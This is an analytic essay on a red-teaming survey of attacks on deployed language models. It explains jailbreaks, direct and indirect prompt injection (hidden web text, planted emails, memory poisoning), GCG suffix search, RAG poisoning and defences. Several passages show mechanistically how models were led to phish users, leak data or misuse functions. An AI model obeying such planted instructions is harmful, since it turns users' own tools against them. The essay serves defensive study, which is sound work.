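# Attacks on deployed language models in Apurv Verma's red-teaming survey: jailbreaks, prompt injection and extraction

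## How the survey sorts attacks by access and goal

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Companies build LLMs into chatbots, email programs, and tools for code review and legal document analysis, all of which give outsiders some way to put text in front of the model. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. It began in US military simulations in the 1960s and spread to computer and airport security before anyone applied it to language models. A red team needs a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, what they can access and what they can do.

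*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) proposes a threat model for LLM applications and sorts the published attacks by it. Its ten authors worked at Bloomberg, the New Jersey Institute of Technology or Harvard University. The first version, posted in July 2024, leaves out ordinary software exploits and attacks on models that also take images. A revised version (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025, with several attacks moved to new headings.

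Verma and colleagues wrote for people who build LLM applications and have to decide where to put the defences, which explains their complaint about earlier surveys. Many of those surveys sorted attacks by type of harm, such as hate speech, misinformation or privacy leakage. Verma and colleagues grant that this suits a policy maker who wants to know how ready a model is for each risk. It is less useful to a developer, because the label "hate speech" doesn't show which part of the system let the attack through. Other surveys sorted attacks by technique, for instance manual or automated, but Verma and colleagues write that these schemes "lack the description of a corresponding threat model". Their own scheme sorts attacks by entry point, the part of a system through which an attack comes in.

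### What an application consists of

Following a customer's question through a typical application shows where the entry points are. The customer types some text, and the application inserts it into a template next to the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model and is usually hidden from the user. Many applications also run a search and add the results to the prompt so that the model can answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software then sends the full prompt to the model through a programming interface (API), where it can also set options such as how randomly the model chooses tokens. The model generates a reply, and the application may filter it, display it, or use it to trigger another action, such as a database query.

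*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as though it were a command.

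### Four goals

Verma and colleagues take four attacker goals that Papernot and colleagues used for machine learning in general in 2018 and extend them to LLMs.

- **Confidentiality.** The attacker wants the provider's or developer's property: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the application's prompts, or other trade secrets.
- **Integrity.** The attacker wants harmful or incorrect output. The survey's cast here includes a hostile journalist fishing for false statements, and a hacker who slips phishing messages into a model's replies or security holes into the code it writes.
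- **Availability.** The attacker wants to degrade the quality of the output, slow it down or cut off access, for instance by exhausting the provider's processors or using up an application's API quota.
- **Privacy.** The attacker wants sensitive user data, or other confidential data that went into training.

The boundaries between the categories are a bit unclear. Degraded output counts as a loss of availability and incorrect output as a loss of integrity, so a sufficiently bad answer is both. Confidentiality and privacy both concern stolen information and differ roughly in whose information it was.

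### Five entry points

Verma and colleagues draw the entry points as five numbered boxes, ordered from the least attacker access needed to the most. Boxes 1 and 2 represent black-box access, where the attacker can only query the model, and boxes 4 and 5 represent transparent access, where the attacker can see its weights and internal workings.

Box 1 is the application input, the text field that any user sees. Attackers here can only write text and have no direct access to the system prompt, although their text is placed next to it. This is the widest of the five attack surfaces because anyone can try it. Jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model ignore its safety training or the application's instructions, typically enter here. A company worried about a hostile journalist should probably look here first. These attacks usually target integrity, but they can also compromise confidentiality.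 In a test on a fictional food-delivery service, Pelrine and colleagues got the model to disclose descriptions of the application's internal functions just by typing requests.

Box 2 is the API, which takes some programming skill to use and which end users of consumer products typically never touch. An attacker with API access can adjust the generation options, send queries in bulk and analyze the outputs statistically. The survey also puts stored embeddings and proxy models in this box. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text in a search database, and proxy models are models the attacker fully controls and uses as practice targets. Most of the theft in the survey falls in this box. The survey calls these thefts inversion attacks, and they use a model's outputs to recover training data (privacy) or prompts and weights (confidentiality).

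Box 2 also includes side channels, which are leaks that arise from sensible engineering choices. For example, developers commonly remove duplicate passages from training data, so the presence of one passage can reveal that the filter removed another. Another case involves mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to one of several sub-networks with limited capacity. Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that a malicious query can take up capacity needed by another user's query in the same batch, changing that user's answer.

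Box 3 is the in-context data: retrieved documents, search indexes, databases, worked examples in the prompt, and descriptions of the tools the model may call. The attacker plants something in this material and waits for the application to fetch it. The survey calls this an infusion attack. In its best-known example, hidden text on a web page led Microsoft's Bing chatbot to offer a user a fraudulent link. This was a breach of integrity. Box 3's position in the ordering is debatable, because tampering with a company's private database takes more access than an API account, but publishing a web page takes less and doesn't require the attacker to have ever used the application.

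Box 4 is the model's internals. An attacker with this access can read and change the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and use them to break its safety behaviour. Verma and colleagues think the most likely attacker is an insider or an intelligence agency, since few others have this level of access to a commercial system. Box 5 is the training process. An attacker who can alter the training data, the learning algorithm or the weights can build a fault into a model before anyone uses it.

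The entry point matters even when the goal stays the same. Suppose a travel agency's assistant answers customers from web pages, and a hotel owner attacks its integrity by trying to make it say that the hotel next door has closed. The owner can get the assistant to say this through the application input, but the false claim appears only in the owner's own conversation. If the owner instead uses the in-context data, by planting the claim on a page the assistant is likely to fetch, other customers who ask about hotels get the wrong answer. An accomplice at the firm that hosts the model might use its internals, tampering with the computation as it runs, so that the answer is false even when the web pages are accurate and the customers' questions are harmless. The agency would need a separate defence for each entry point, because filtering what customers type would not catch the planted page,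 and vetting pages would not stop the accomplice.

The survey has an extra class, compound systems attacks, for applications in which several models and tools pass text to one another. Some of these attacks do not fit on a single five-box diagram, so the authors suggest picturing several connected copies of it.

### Filing by the highest access

An attack can require quite different levels of access to plan and to execute. Verma and colleagues classify it by the higher of the two. In their example, the attacker uses the planning phase to hide a trigger word or phrase in the training data, so that the model learns to misbehave whenever it meets that trigger. In the execution phase, the attacker types the trigger. This looks like any other message at box 1, but the attack counts as a training attack because planting the trigger required access to the training data.

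That seems right for planted triggers, but the rule is more awkward for software that searches automatically for jailbreaks. Some of these programs use the target model's own weights to find a prompt. The 2025 version classes them as training attacks, even though they leave the weights unchanged and produce a piece of text. If an attacker runs the same kind of search on a proxy model and uses the result against a commercial model, it counts as a direct attack at box 2, since the attacker has only queried the real target. The authors concede that the two methods are "quite similar". They say they put a method in the second group if its inventors had run thorough experiments on whether the prompts transfer, so its classification depends partly on what the inventors chose to test.

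Verma and colleagues also note that the inventor of such a prompt may publish it, after which anybody can paste it into a chat window. The heading refers to the access the inventor needed, so a developer would be mistaken to read "training attack" as "only insiders can do this".

### Other ways of sorting the same attacks

A rival survey, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to the objection to sorting by harm. Lin and colleagues reviewed the existing lists of harm types and found that they often overlap and leave gaps, though one of the most detailed has 61 specific harms. They sorted attacks instead by the model ability each one exploits: continuing whatever text comes before, following instructions, or generalising, for example to other languages. Their last group, for attackers who directly change the model's parameters, activations or configuration,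 is really an access category.

Lin and colleagues call this classification "more fundamental". I think that is hard to dispute in one respect, because the classification helps explain why an attack works.

A scheme based on entry points groups together two jailbreaks typed into the same text field, even though they may exploit different model abilities and need different fixes. A list of abilities is little help to a developer who wants to know who could mount an attack.

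A shorter guide from the bank Capital One illustrates the drawback of sorting by technique that Verma and colleagues complained of. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into prompt-based, token-based, gradient-based and infrastructure attacks. The infrastructure group includes poisoned training data, malicious documents in a knowledge base, and the theft of training data and model parameters. By entry point, these fall into boxes 5, 3 and 2, and different people in a company would have to deal with them. Indirect prompt injection, which plants instructions in material that a model reads, appears under both prompt-based and infrastructure attacks. However, Purpura and colleagues wanted a quick overview for people building a red-teaming system, and four broad groups may be enough for that.

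In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues reverse the order of the entry-point scheme, sorting attacks first by the property the attacker wants to compromise and then by the capability the attacker needs. Indirect prompt injection therefore appears three times, under availability, integrity and privacy. Their goals also differ from the survey's four. They put jailbreaks in a separate category for misuse, meaning the circumvention of limits on what a model may produce, whereas Verma and colleagues class them as attacks on integrity. The NIST report also treats stealing a system prompt as a privacy attack, while the survey treats it as a confidentiality attack, so tallies of "privacy attacks" from the two documents are not comparable.

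### Two meanings of "inference"

The word "inference" is even more confusing. In machine learning it means running a finished model, so "inference-time attack" commonly means any attack on a model in use. Vassilev and colleagues use the phrase that way, so they count ordinary prompt injection as an inference-time attack. The survey's "Inference Attack" is far narrower and requires access to the model's activations. Membership inference, the standard name for working out whether a given text was in the training data, has little to do with either. The survey files it under inversion.

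Verma and colleagues define an Inference Attack as one in which the attacker has the model's weights, and hence its activations, but lacks the computing power to retrain it. Running a model takes a forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. An Inference Attack interferes only with the forward pass, typically by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations to steer the output in a chosen direction. The prompt can be harmless, so an input filter would find nothing wrong, and the stored weights don't change. The class also includes tampering with the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and with the step that picks each next token. For a red team, these attacks need little computing power, but they take expertise, the results are hard to document and reproduce, and the makers of commercial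 models rarely grant the necessary access.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The 2024 version called this class "Inference-Time Attacks", so the revision removed the exact clash with NIST's phrase, though the two can still be confused. The larger change is to jailbreaks, which in 2024 had their own class, tied to box 1. "Direct Attack" then meant an attack through box 2, with its API options, embeddings and proxy models. In 2025 "Direct Attacks" covers jailbreaks, inversion and side channels, which is more or less everything an attacker can do by querying a model from outside. A statement about "direct attacks" that cites the survey can therefore include or exclude jailbreaks, depending on the version.

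The authors did not carry the merger through everywhere. In their closing advice in 2025, they still warn against a narrow focus on "prompt-based jailbreaks" and "direct attacks", as if the two were separate. The merger also makes a useful distinction harder to find. In 2024, the top level of the scheme separated attacks that anyone with a chat window can try from attacks that take a programmer with an API account, which is useful for a company deciding what to fix first. In the revised version, readers have to look for this distinction in the subheadings or the numbered boxes.

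## Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection

A person who attacks a chatbot through its text box faces a model that has learned first to predict text from a huge collection, then to follow instructions, and finally, in safety training, to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails, and Verma and colleagues use both to explain a long list of jailbreaks.

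One reason is competing objectives. The model has learned to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In an example from *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), a user presents a forbidden request as material for teaching or research, which makes the model more inclined to help. Wei and colleagues also point to the model's training to predict text. Once the model has begun to answer, a sudden refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so it tends to carry on.

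The other reason is mismatched generalization. A model's pretraining text is far more varied than the examples in its safety training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. To check the first idea, they reversed the instructions in an attack that relied on instructions about wording. Its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their length or oddity. A comparison between models supported the second idea. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, while GPT-4 could read them, which also led it to answer some that it should have refused.

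This evidence is good but indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not inspect how the companies had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

If the hypothesis is right, the two causes need different remedies. Safety training on more languages and formats should narrow the mismatch, but it would leave the competition between objectives in place. Wei and colleagues argue that building larger models alone will fix neither. Verma and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which larger models trained on human feedback were considerably harder to attack. The two findings are compatible because a more capable model can resist old attacks and still be open to new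 ones. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, role-play attacks worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, while some of the more complex attacks worked only on GPT-4.

### Why direct injection sits with jailbreaks

Direct prompt injection is user input meant to override the instructions already in the prompt. Verma and colleagues group it with manual jailbreaks because an attacker needs only the application's text field for either. Their loose definition of a jailbreak also covers both.

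The grouping makes sense for someone deciding which input to monitor, but it obscures a difference in whose rules the attacker is breaking. Suppose a user persuades a translation bot to write a poem. The bot has disobeyed its developer, but a poem is harmless, so the model's safety training gives it no reason to refuse. The developer needs a model that puts the developer's instructions above the user's when they conflict. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to do this, under the name "instruction hierarchy". Such training would help the translation bot, but it would do less against a request for dangerous information that contradicts nothing in the system prompt, because the model has to recognise the danger for itself.

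### Two collections of attacks

The survey draws on two large collections of human-written prompts, and they measure different things.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Verma and colleagues give the total as 6,847 prompts over six months. That number is probably a slip, because the first version of the study reports 6,387, collected between late December 2022 and early May 2023, and *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) cites the same figure. Only 666 of the prompts were jailbreaks, identified mainly by users' tags, and the rest were ordinary prompts used for comparison. A later version extended the collection to December 2023 and brought the number of jailbreak prompts to 1,405.

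The jailbreaks on Reddit averaged 502 tokens, compared with 179 for ordinary prompts. But Shen and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a jailbreak's length and its success.

They also tried the jailbreaks on several models with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The survey repeats their finding that political lobbying, pornography and legal opinions were the most vulnerable areas. In the later version's figures for GPT-3.5, the model answered about 97% of the lobbying questions without any jailbreak and about 90% on average with one. For legal opinions, the rate was 78% with or without a jailbreak. These areas rank as vulnerable mostly because the model rarely refused the questions in the first place. The jailbreaks had a much bigger effect on questions about illegal activity, where the average success rate rose from 5% to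 52%. A red team that ranks risks only by the final success rate would therefore put its effort in the wrong place.

Schulhoff and colleagues organised HackAPrompt, a competition with $37,500 in prizes. More than 2,800 people took part and wrote over 600,000 prompts against GPT-3, ChatGPT and FlanT5-XXL. Each of the ten challenges gave the model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence or suggesting a film title, and contestants had to make it output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. The organisers chose harmless targets, partly so that a computer could check the answers. HackAPrompt therefore mainly tests direct prompt injection. It is weaker evidence of whether a model will give out dangerous information, although the survey describes HackAPrompt's categories as a classification of "jailbreaking prompts".

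Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, even though the organisers had thought their prompts were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

The success rates depend on which prompts are counted. In the practice area, where people experimented freely, 7.7% of about 560,000 prompts worked. Of the roughly 41,600 prompts that contestants formally submitted, 83.2% worked, because people submitted prompts they had already seen work. Both figures are rates per prompt, so they don't measure the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds. An attacker who fails twelve times and succeeds on the thirteenth has a success rate of about 8% but has still broken the application. Contestants could also see the full prompt template they were attacking, which real users often can't.

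### When user input reaches an application's functions

The models in HackAPrompt could only write text. Many applications also let the model call functions, which are pieces of the developer's software that look something up or carry out an action. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, built a GPT-4 assistant for a fictional food-delivery service to see what a hostile customer could do with such functions. Its functions showed the menu, placed orders and checked whether a customer was eligible for a refund.

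The assistant described its functions to anyone who asked and called them with whatever values the user supplied, without checking that the values were of the right type. It also helped to plan and attempt an attack on one of the functions. Pelrine and colleagues present this as a case study without success rates, so it shows that such an attack was possible in 2023 but not how often it would work.

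Their advice to developers, however, is to treat any function the model can call as though it were open to the public. In the food-delivery example, the refund function should itself check who is asking and what they ordered. A customer who manipulates the assistant then gains very little. This is ordinary software security, and it works even if the model fails.

### Automated attacks

Writing jailbreaks by hand takes time, so researchers use other models to write them. In the basic loop, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether the reply was harmful. In more developed versions, the attacker also receives the result of its last attempt and uses it to revise the prompt. The loop can run thousands of times without supervision.

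The results of automated tests depend on the judge. Verma and colleagues point out that a system that uses GPT-4 as its judge can be only as good as GPT-4 at spotting harm. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and count an invented, useless answer as a real breach. The figures can therefore be too low or too high, and a company should read a sample of the replies before trusting the figures.

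Automated attacks also tend to be repetitive. Verma and colleagues cite work by Kour and colleagues in which human attacks were diverse while machine-written ones clustered, although newer methods have narrowed the gap. They also cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which people did much better than automated methods over several turns of conversation. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2026), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian model and collected 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts in each. They explain that long conversations are hard to police because the intent can be spread across messages that look innocent individually, so a judge or filter that reads only the latest message may miss it.

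Suffix search, by contrast, doesn't need an attacker model that can write. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses optimization to find text that, when added to a request, makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing. It doesn't need to specify the rest of the answer because, as Wei and colleagues described, a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

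The survey's highest-access rule puts GCG under Direct Attack when the search runs on a stand-in model and under Training Attack when it runs on the target itself.

Attacks developed on the target model carry different risks from those developed on a stand-in. An attacker who has the target's weights can keep adjusting the text until it works on that model, while text developed on a stand-in often fails to transfer to the target. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found transfer rates ranging from 84% on some models to about 2% on Claude. They suggested that their method did well against OpenAI's models partly because one of their stand-ins was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

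Verma and colleagues also warn that transfer is not well understood. They credit the evidence to "Liu et al.", but the experiments they describe match those in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), which found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Meade and colleagues also found that models whose safety training used comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even when the search for triggers ran directly on them. Models trained only on example answers were highly susceptible, though they looked safe in ordinary use.

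So the rule does separate reliable attacks from unreliable ones, but it goes wrong for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that builds its chatbot on such a model has to assume that any competent programmer, not just an insider, can run the search on an exact copy.

### How far the patches go

Verma and colleagues write that most of the manual attacks they list "have been patched in the latest versions of commercially available LLMs". Shen and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this, having run the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate was 69% on the March version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version.

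They then put harmless questions inside the jailbreaks that no longer worked, and the November model refused to answer even a simple sum. Apparently, either the model had learned to recognise the prompts or OpenAI had added a filter that did. Lightly rewording the jailbreaks restored part of their effect. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 similarly refused every harmful request that came with role-play, as well as a harmless one, but it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

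It is therefore fair to call the particular prompts patched, but not the weakness behind them. Later in the survey, Verma and colleagues similarly warn that a patch may be too narrow or may stop working in a later version of the model. They suggest keeping old attacks as a standing test, much as software engineers rerun tests for bugs they have already fixed. Such a test should include reworded attacks and some harmless requests, or a company could pass it just by blocking familiar phrases.

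Newer evidence suggests that jailbreaking has become harder but is still possible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system it tested. Finding one took its experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Many attackers will give up long before then, so the added time helps defenders.

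### Stacked defences

No single defence stops every attack, so Verma and colleagues recommend using several. A developer can filter what users type, choose a model with good safety training, and filter its replies. They compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. They expect this to work because the mistakes of different defences are "likely to be uncorrelated", but they offer no measurements to support this.

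How much a second filter helps depends on that assumption. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one attack in a hundred. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and one attack in ten still gets through.

Defenses are likely to share blind spots. Wei and colleagues argue that a filter less capable than the model it protects will miss requests that only the model can understand, and adding more filters of the same kind wouldn't help. Shen and colleagues tested three external filters on GPT-3.5, one at a time, and found that each lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks by only 2 to 9 percentage points. They suspected that limited training data weakened all three filters. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesizes that attack techniques a model resists individually can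 succeed in combination.

Filters that make independent mistakes on everyday traffic may fail together under attack, because an attacker searches for the rare prompt that every filter misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks tailored to a particular defence could defeat most of the twelve published defences they examined.

Different layers can still be worth having if they check for different things. A simple filter that flags text statistically unlike normal language catches many of the garbled suffixes that optimization produces, but misses an attack written as a fluent paragraph. A filter that judges meaning may catch the fluent attack but miss the suffixes. Combining filters for a reason the developer can explain in advance is safer than assuming that any two products will fail independently.

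Anthropic has published the most detailed results for a layered system of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one filter on a model's input and another on its output, and trained both on artificial examples that followed a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the system cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. People had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on all the test questions, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. In a later public trial of the improved system, one participant found such a jailbreak.

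In the earlier version, one filter read only the question and the other only the answer, so both could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a filter that reads both. It also reports that combining filters outside the model with a detector that reads the model's internal activations improved protection and used less compute. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.05%. These results support stacking defenses, but the designers had looked for mistakes the layers shared and changed the layers to remove them.

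The filters also apply to a narrow set of dangers. Anthropic built them mainly to stop models from helping with weapons capable of mass casualties, so they screen for a fairly definite kind of content. A direct prompt injection may contain none of it. For example, a customer can talk a shop's assistant into an unauthorised discount using only harmless sentences, and the shop will have to rely on the instruction hierarchy and on checks in its own software.

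## Indirect prompt injection through the data a model reads

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in data the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, without joining the conversation. The victim is usually the person using the assistant.

Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox, look up contacts and send mail. An attacker sends the user an email with an instruction to forward it to everyone in the address book. When the user later asks for a summary of unread mail, the application adds the new emails to the model's prompt, alongside the developer's instructions and the user's request. If the model treats the attacker's instruction as part of its task, it writes calls to the address book and then the mail function, which the application carries out with the user's permissions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term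 "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated this attack on a mock email application they had built.

### Why the model can confuse data with instructions

The confusion starts when the application assembles the prompt. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, write the response *r* of an ordinary RAG system as

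r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ)

Here *i* is the developer's instruction, *q* is the user's question, the *p*s are the *k* retrieved passages, and ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The model receives the result as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can put labels or special markers between the parts, so Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, slightly overstates the problem by writing that nothing inside the sequence marks any part of it as the developer's orders. But the markers are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. A database can avoid SQL injection by fixing the command before it inserts the data, so that the data can't become a command, but a language model has no equivalent step.

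Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document wouldn't work either. If a programmer asks an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools) to install software by following its setup guide, the agent has to act on the guide's instructions. It needs to work out which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it.

### Greshake's tests and the Bing example

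Greshake and colleagues tested their attacks in early 2023 on mock applications built with OpenAI's models, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. In one test on Bing Chat, the hidden text contained instructions to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The researchers posed as a journalist, and the chatbot asked about their work and later used their answers to persuade them to follow a link. The hidden text specified only the goal, so the attacker didn't have to script the persuasion.

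These tests show that the attacks were possible, but Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates. The injections against Copilot became much less effective when the researchers embedded them in larger programs.

Verma and colleagues illustrate this attack with an example from Bing. A user asked for the best films of 2022, and Bing replied with a fraudulent link for an Amazon gift card. One of the web pages it had retrieved contained an instruction in white text, which a person would not notice but the model read like any other text. Microsoft later warned that it might downgrade or delist sites that embed such text.

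The survey cites Andrej Karpathy for this example but introduces it as "one of the attacks" in the work of Greshake and colleagues. In their own, slightly different gift-card test, they put the instruction in hidden comments on a local page and opened the page in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a Bing sidebar could read it. They did this to avoid planting anything on the public web. Their test therefore covered only what Bing did with a planted page, and not the search that finds one, which the film example includes.

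### Planting false facts

An attacker can also corrupt an answer without giving the model any instructions. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind GCG, planted false statements in the database that a RAG system searches. Their attacker chooses a question and a false answer but can't read the database or query the model. Each planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to retrieve it, and must lead the model to the false answer.

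The researchers tried this on 100 factual questions, planting five texts for each in three databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five texts per question. When it used Google's PaLM 2 and the attacker had no access to the search component, it gave the attacker's chosen false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, depending on the database. Without an attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

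A database of millions of texts offers little protection, because the model receives only the five that the search returns. On the smallest database, about 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model received almost no accurate text. Much of the weakness therefore lies in the search, but the model also contributes. When the researchers left out the part of each planted text written for the search, planted texts made up only 48% of the retrieved texts, yet the attack still succeeded 69% of the time.

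The attacker has to anticipate the question, which is easier for "Which hotel should I book?" than for an unusual request. An attacker may need fewer than five planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that plants only one text per question, and it reports better results than earlier methods.

Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because it plants "malicious knowledge" rather than instructions. A filter that looks for commands in retrieved documents might catch the white text in the Bing example, but a fluent paragraph that names the wrong chief executive contains no command to detect.

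### What belongs in the Infusion class

Verma and colleagues put both kinds of attack in their Infusion class, which covers attacks through in-context data. They define the class as smuggling in a harmful instruction. PoisonedRAG does not strictly fit that definition, but it also works through in-context data. The class also includes tampered tool descriptions and worked examples. In BadChain, which they cite, the attacker alters some examples of step-by-step reasoning so that the model learns to insert a bad step.

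The survey ranks in-context data above the API in the access an attacker needs, even though anyone can publish a web page. The ranking is also a doubtful guide to skill. Verma and colleagues write that attackers' technical expertise typically rises with access, but Greshake and colleagues observed that prompt injection takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on language models and almost no control over the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

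The survey's high ranking of infusion attacks may be partly due to an example that is an attack on training. When Verma and colleagues discuss who could carry out an infusion attack, they describe editing Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot so that the false text ends up in training data. They reasonably judge that a state is more likely to do this than a hostile journalist. Their overview chart lists the attack under both Infusion and Training. An attacker who targets a live search doesn't need such careful timing.

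Many-shot jailbreaking is harder to justify as an infusion attack. It fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests, which a user can do alone through the text box. By the survey's highest-access rule, it belongs with the manual jailbreaks. The chart puts it under Infusion, presumably because it works through examples in the prompt, but the survey set out to sort attacks by access rather than technique.

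Tools cause a similar problem. The survey's text discusses compromised functions under Direct Attack, with the example of a food-delivery assistant that Pelrine and colleagues manipulated by typing requests. Its table of attacker capabilities, however, lists compromised external tools under Infusion. Both placements can be right because they describe different attackers. A customer who gets an assistant to misuse its refund function only has to type requests, while someone who controls an outside weather service can put instructions in the data it returns. The survey would be clearer if it drew this distinction.

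Verma and colleagues say that the lower levels of their scheme are "grouped more loosely", and they never promised that each attack would have only one possible place. That doesn't excuse putting many-shot jailbreaking under Infusion, which is a top-level class. A company that took the chart literally might check its documents for this attack but not the text that users type. The class is still useful to developers because it directs their attention to everything in the prompt that the user didn't type, and they can ask where each item came from and who could have changed it.

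### Separating, sandboxing and voting

Verma and colleagues suggest separating data from instructions, for instance with quotation marks or other formatting around the data. They compare this to the standard remedy for SQL injection and say that it "could" be viable. Their caution is justified, because a database enforces the separation, while a model only tends to follow it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) classes one such method, spotlighting, as a heuristic and notes that it was one of twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues beat with adaptive attacks.

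The survey also recommends sandboxing tools, which means running each one in isolation and checking what passes between them. This limits the damage from a successful injection. If the tool that reads web pages can't reach the user's files, a malicious page can't use it to steal them. Sandboxing doesn't stop an injection from causing a false answer, and it can't block actions the assistant legitimately needs, such as sending email in the case of an email assistant.

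The third defence suits RAG systems that answer questions. The application divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can affect only its own group. Verma and colleagues mistakenly credit this "isolate-then-aggregate" method to Zou and colleagues in both their text and their table of defences. The method comes from Xiang and colleagues, whose paper the survey cites elsewhere for its guarantees. Zou and colleagues' paper, *PoisonedRAG*, presents the attack and finds the defences it tests insufficient.

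Combining the answers safely is the difficult part, because a malicious answer could contain instructions. One version of the method takes keywords from each answer, counts each once per answer, and keeps only the common ones. The model then writes a final reply from those keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the groups' probabilities for each next token, so that no single group can dominate the choice.

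For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove a minimum answer quality regardless of what an attacker writes in a limited number of planted passages. Their tests mostly allowed one malicious passage among ten. On the RealtimeQA question set, their system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, against 69% for ordinary RAG. The proof guaranteed correct answers for 38%. The system cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

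The guarantee requires useful passages to outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a travel assistant retrieves ten pages, and one of them falsely says that a hotel has closed. The defence rejects the false claim if five other pages show that the hotel is open, but if only one other page mentions the hotel, the assistant can't tell which is right. The defence would also have been little help in the main PoisonedRAG tests, where nearly all the retrieved texts were malicious. And it doesn't suit an agent that has to act on a single email, because there are no other passages to compare it with.

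### How often injections work in 2026

Deployed products remain vulnerable. *Grok chat history leak* (2026), from the security firm Adversa AI, describes an attack that extracted full chat histories from the Grok chatbot without the user clicking on anything. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, was among the targets. One of the attacks poisoned an agent's memory. Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a mock assistant could save an injection to its memory and be compromised by it again in a later session.

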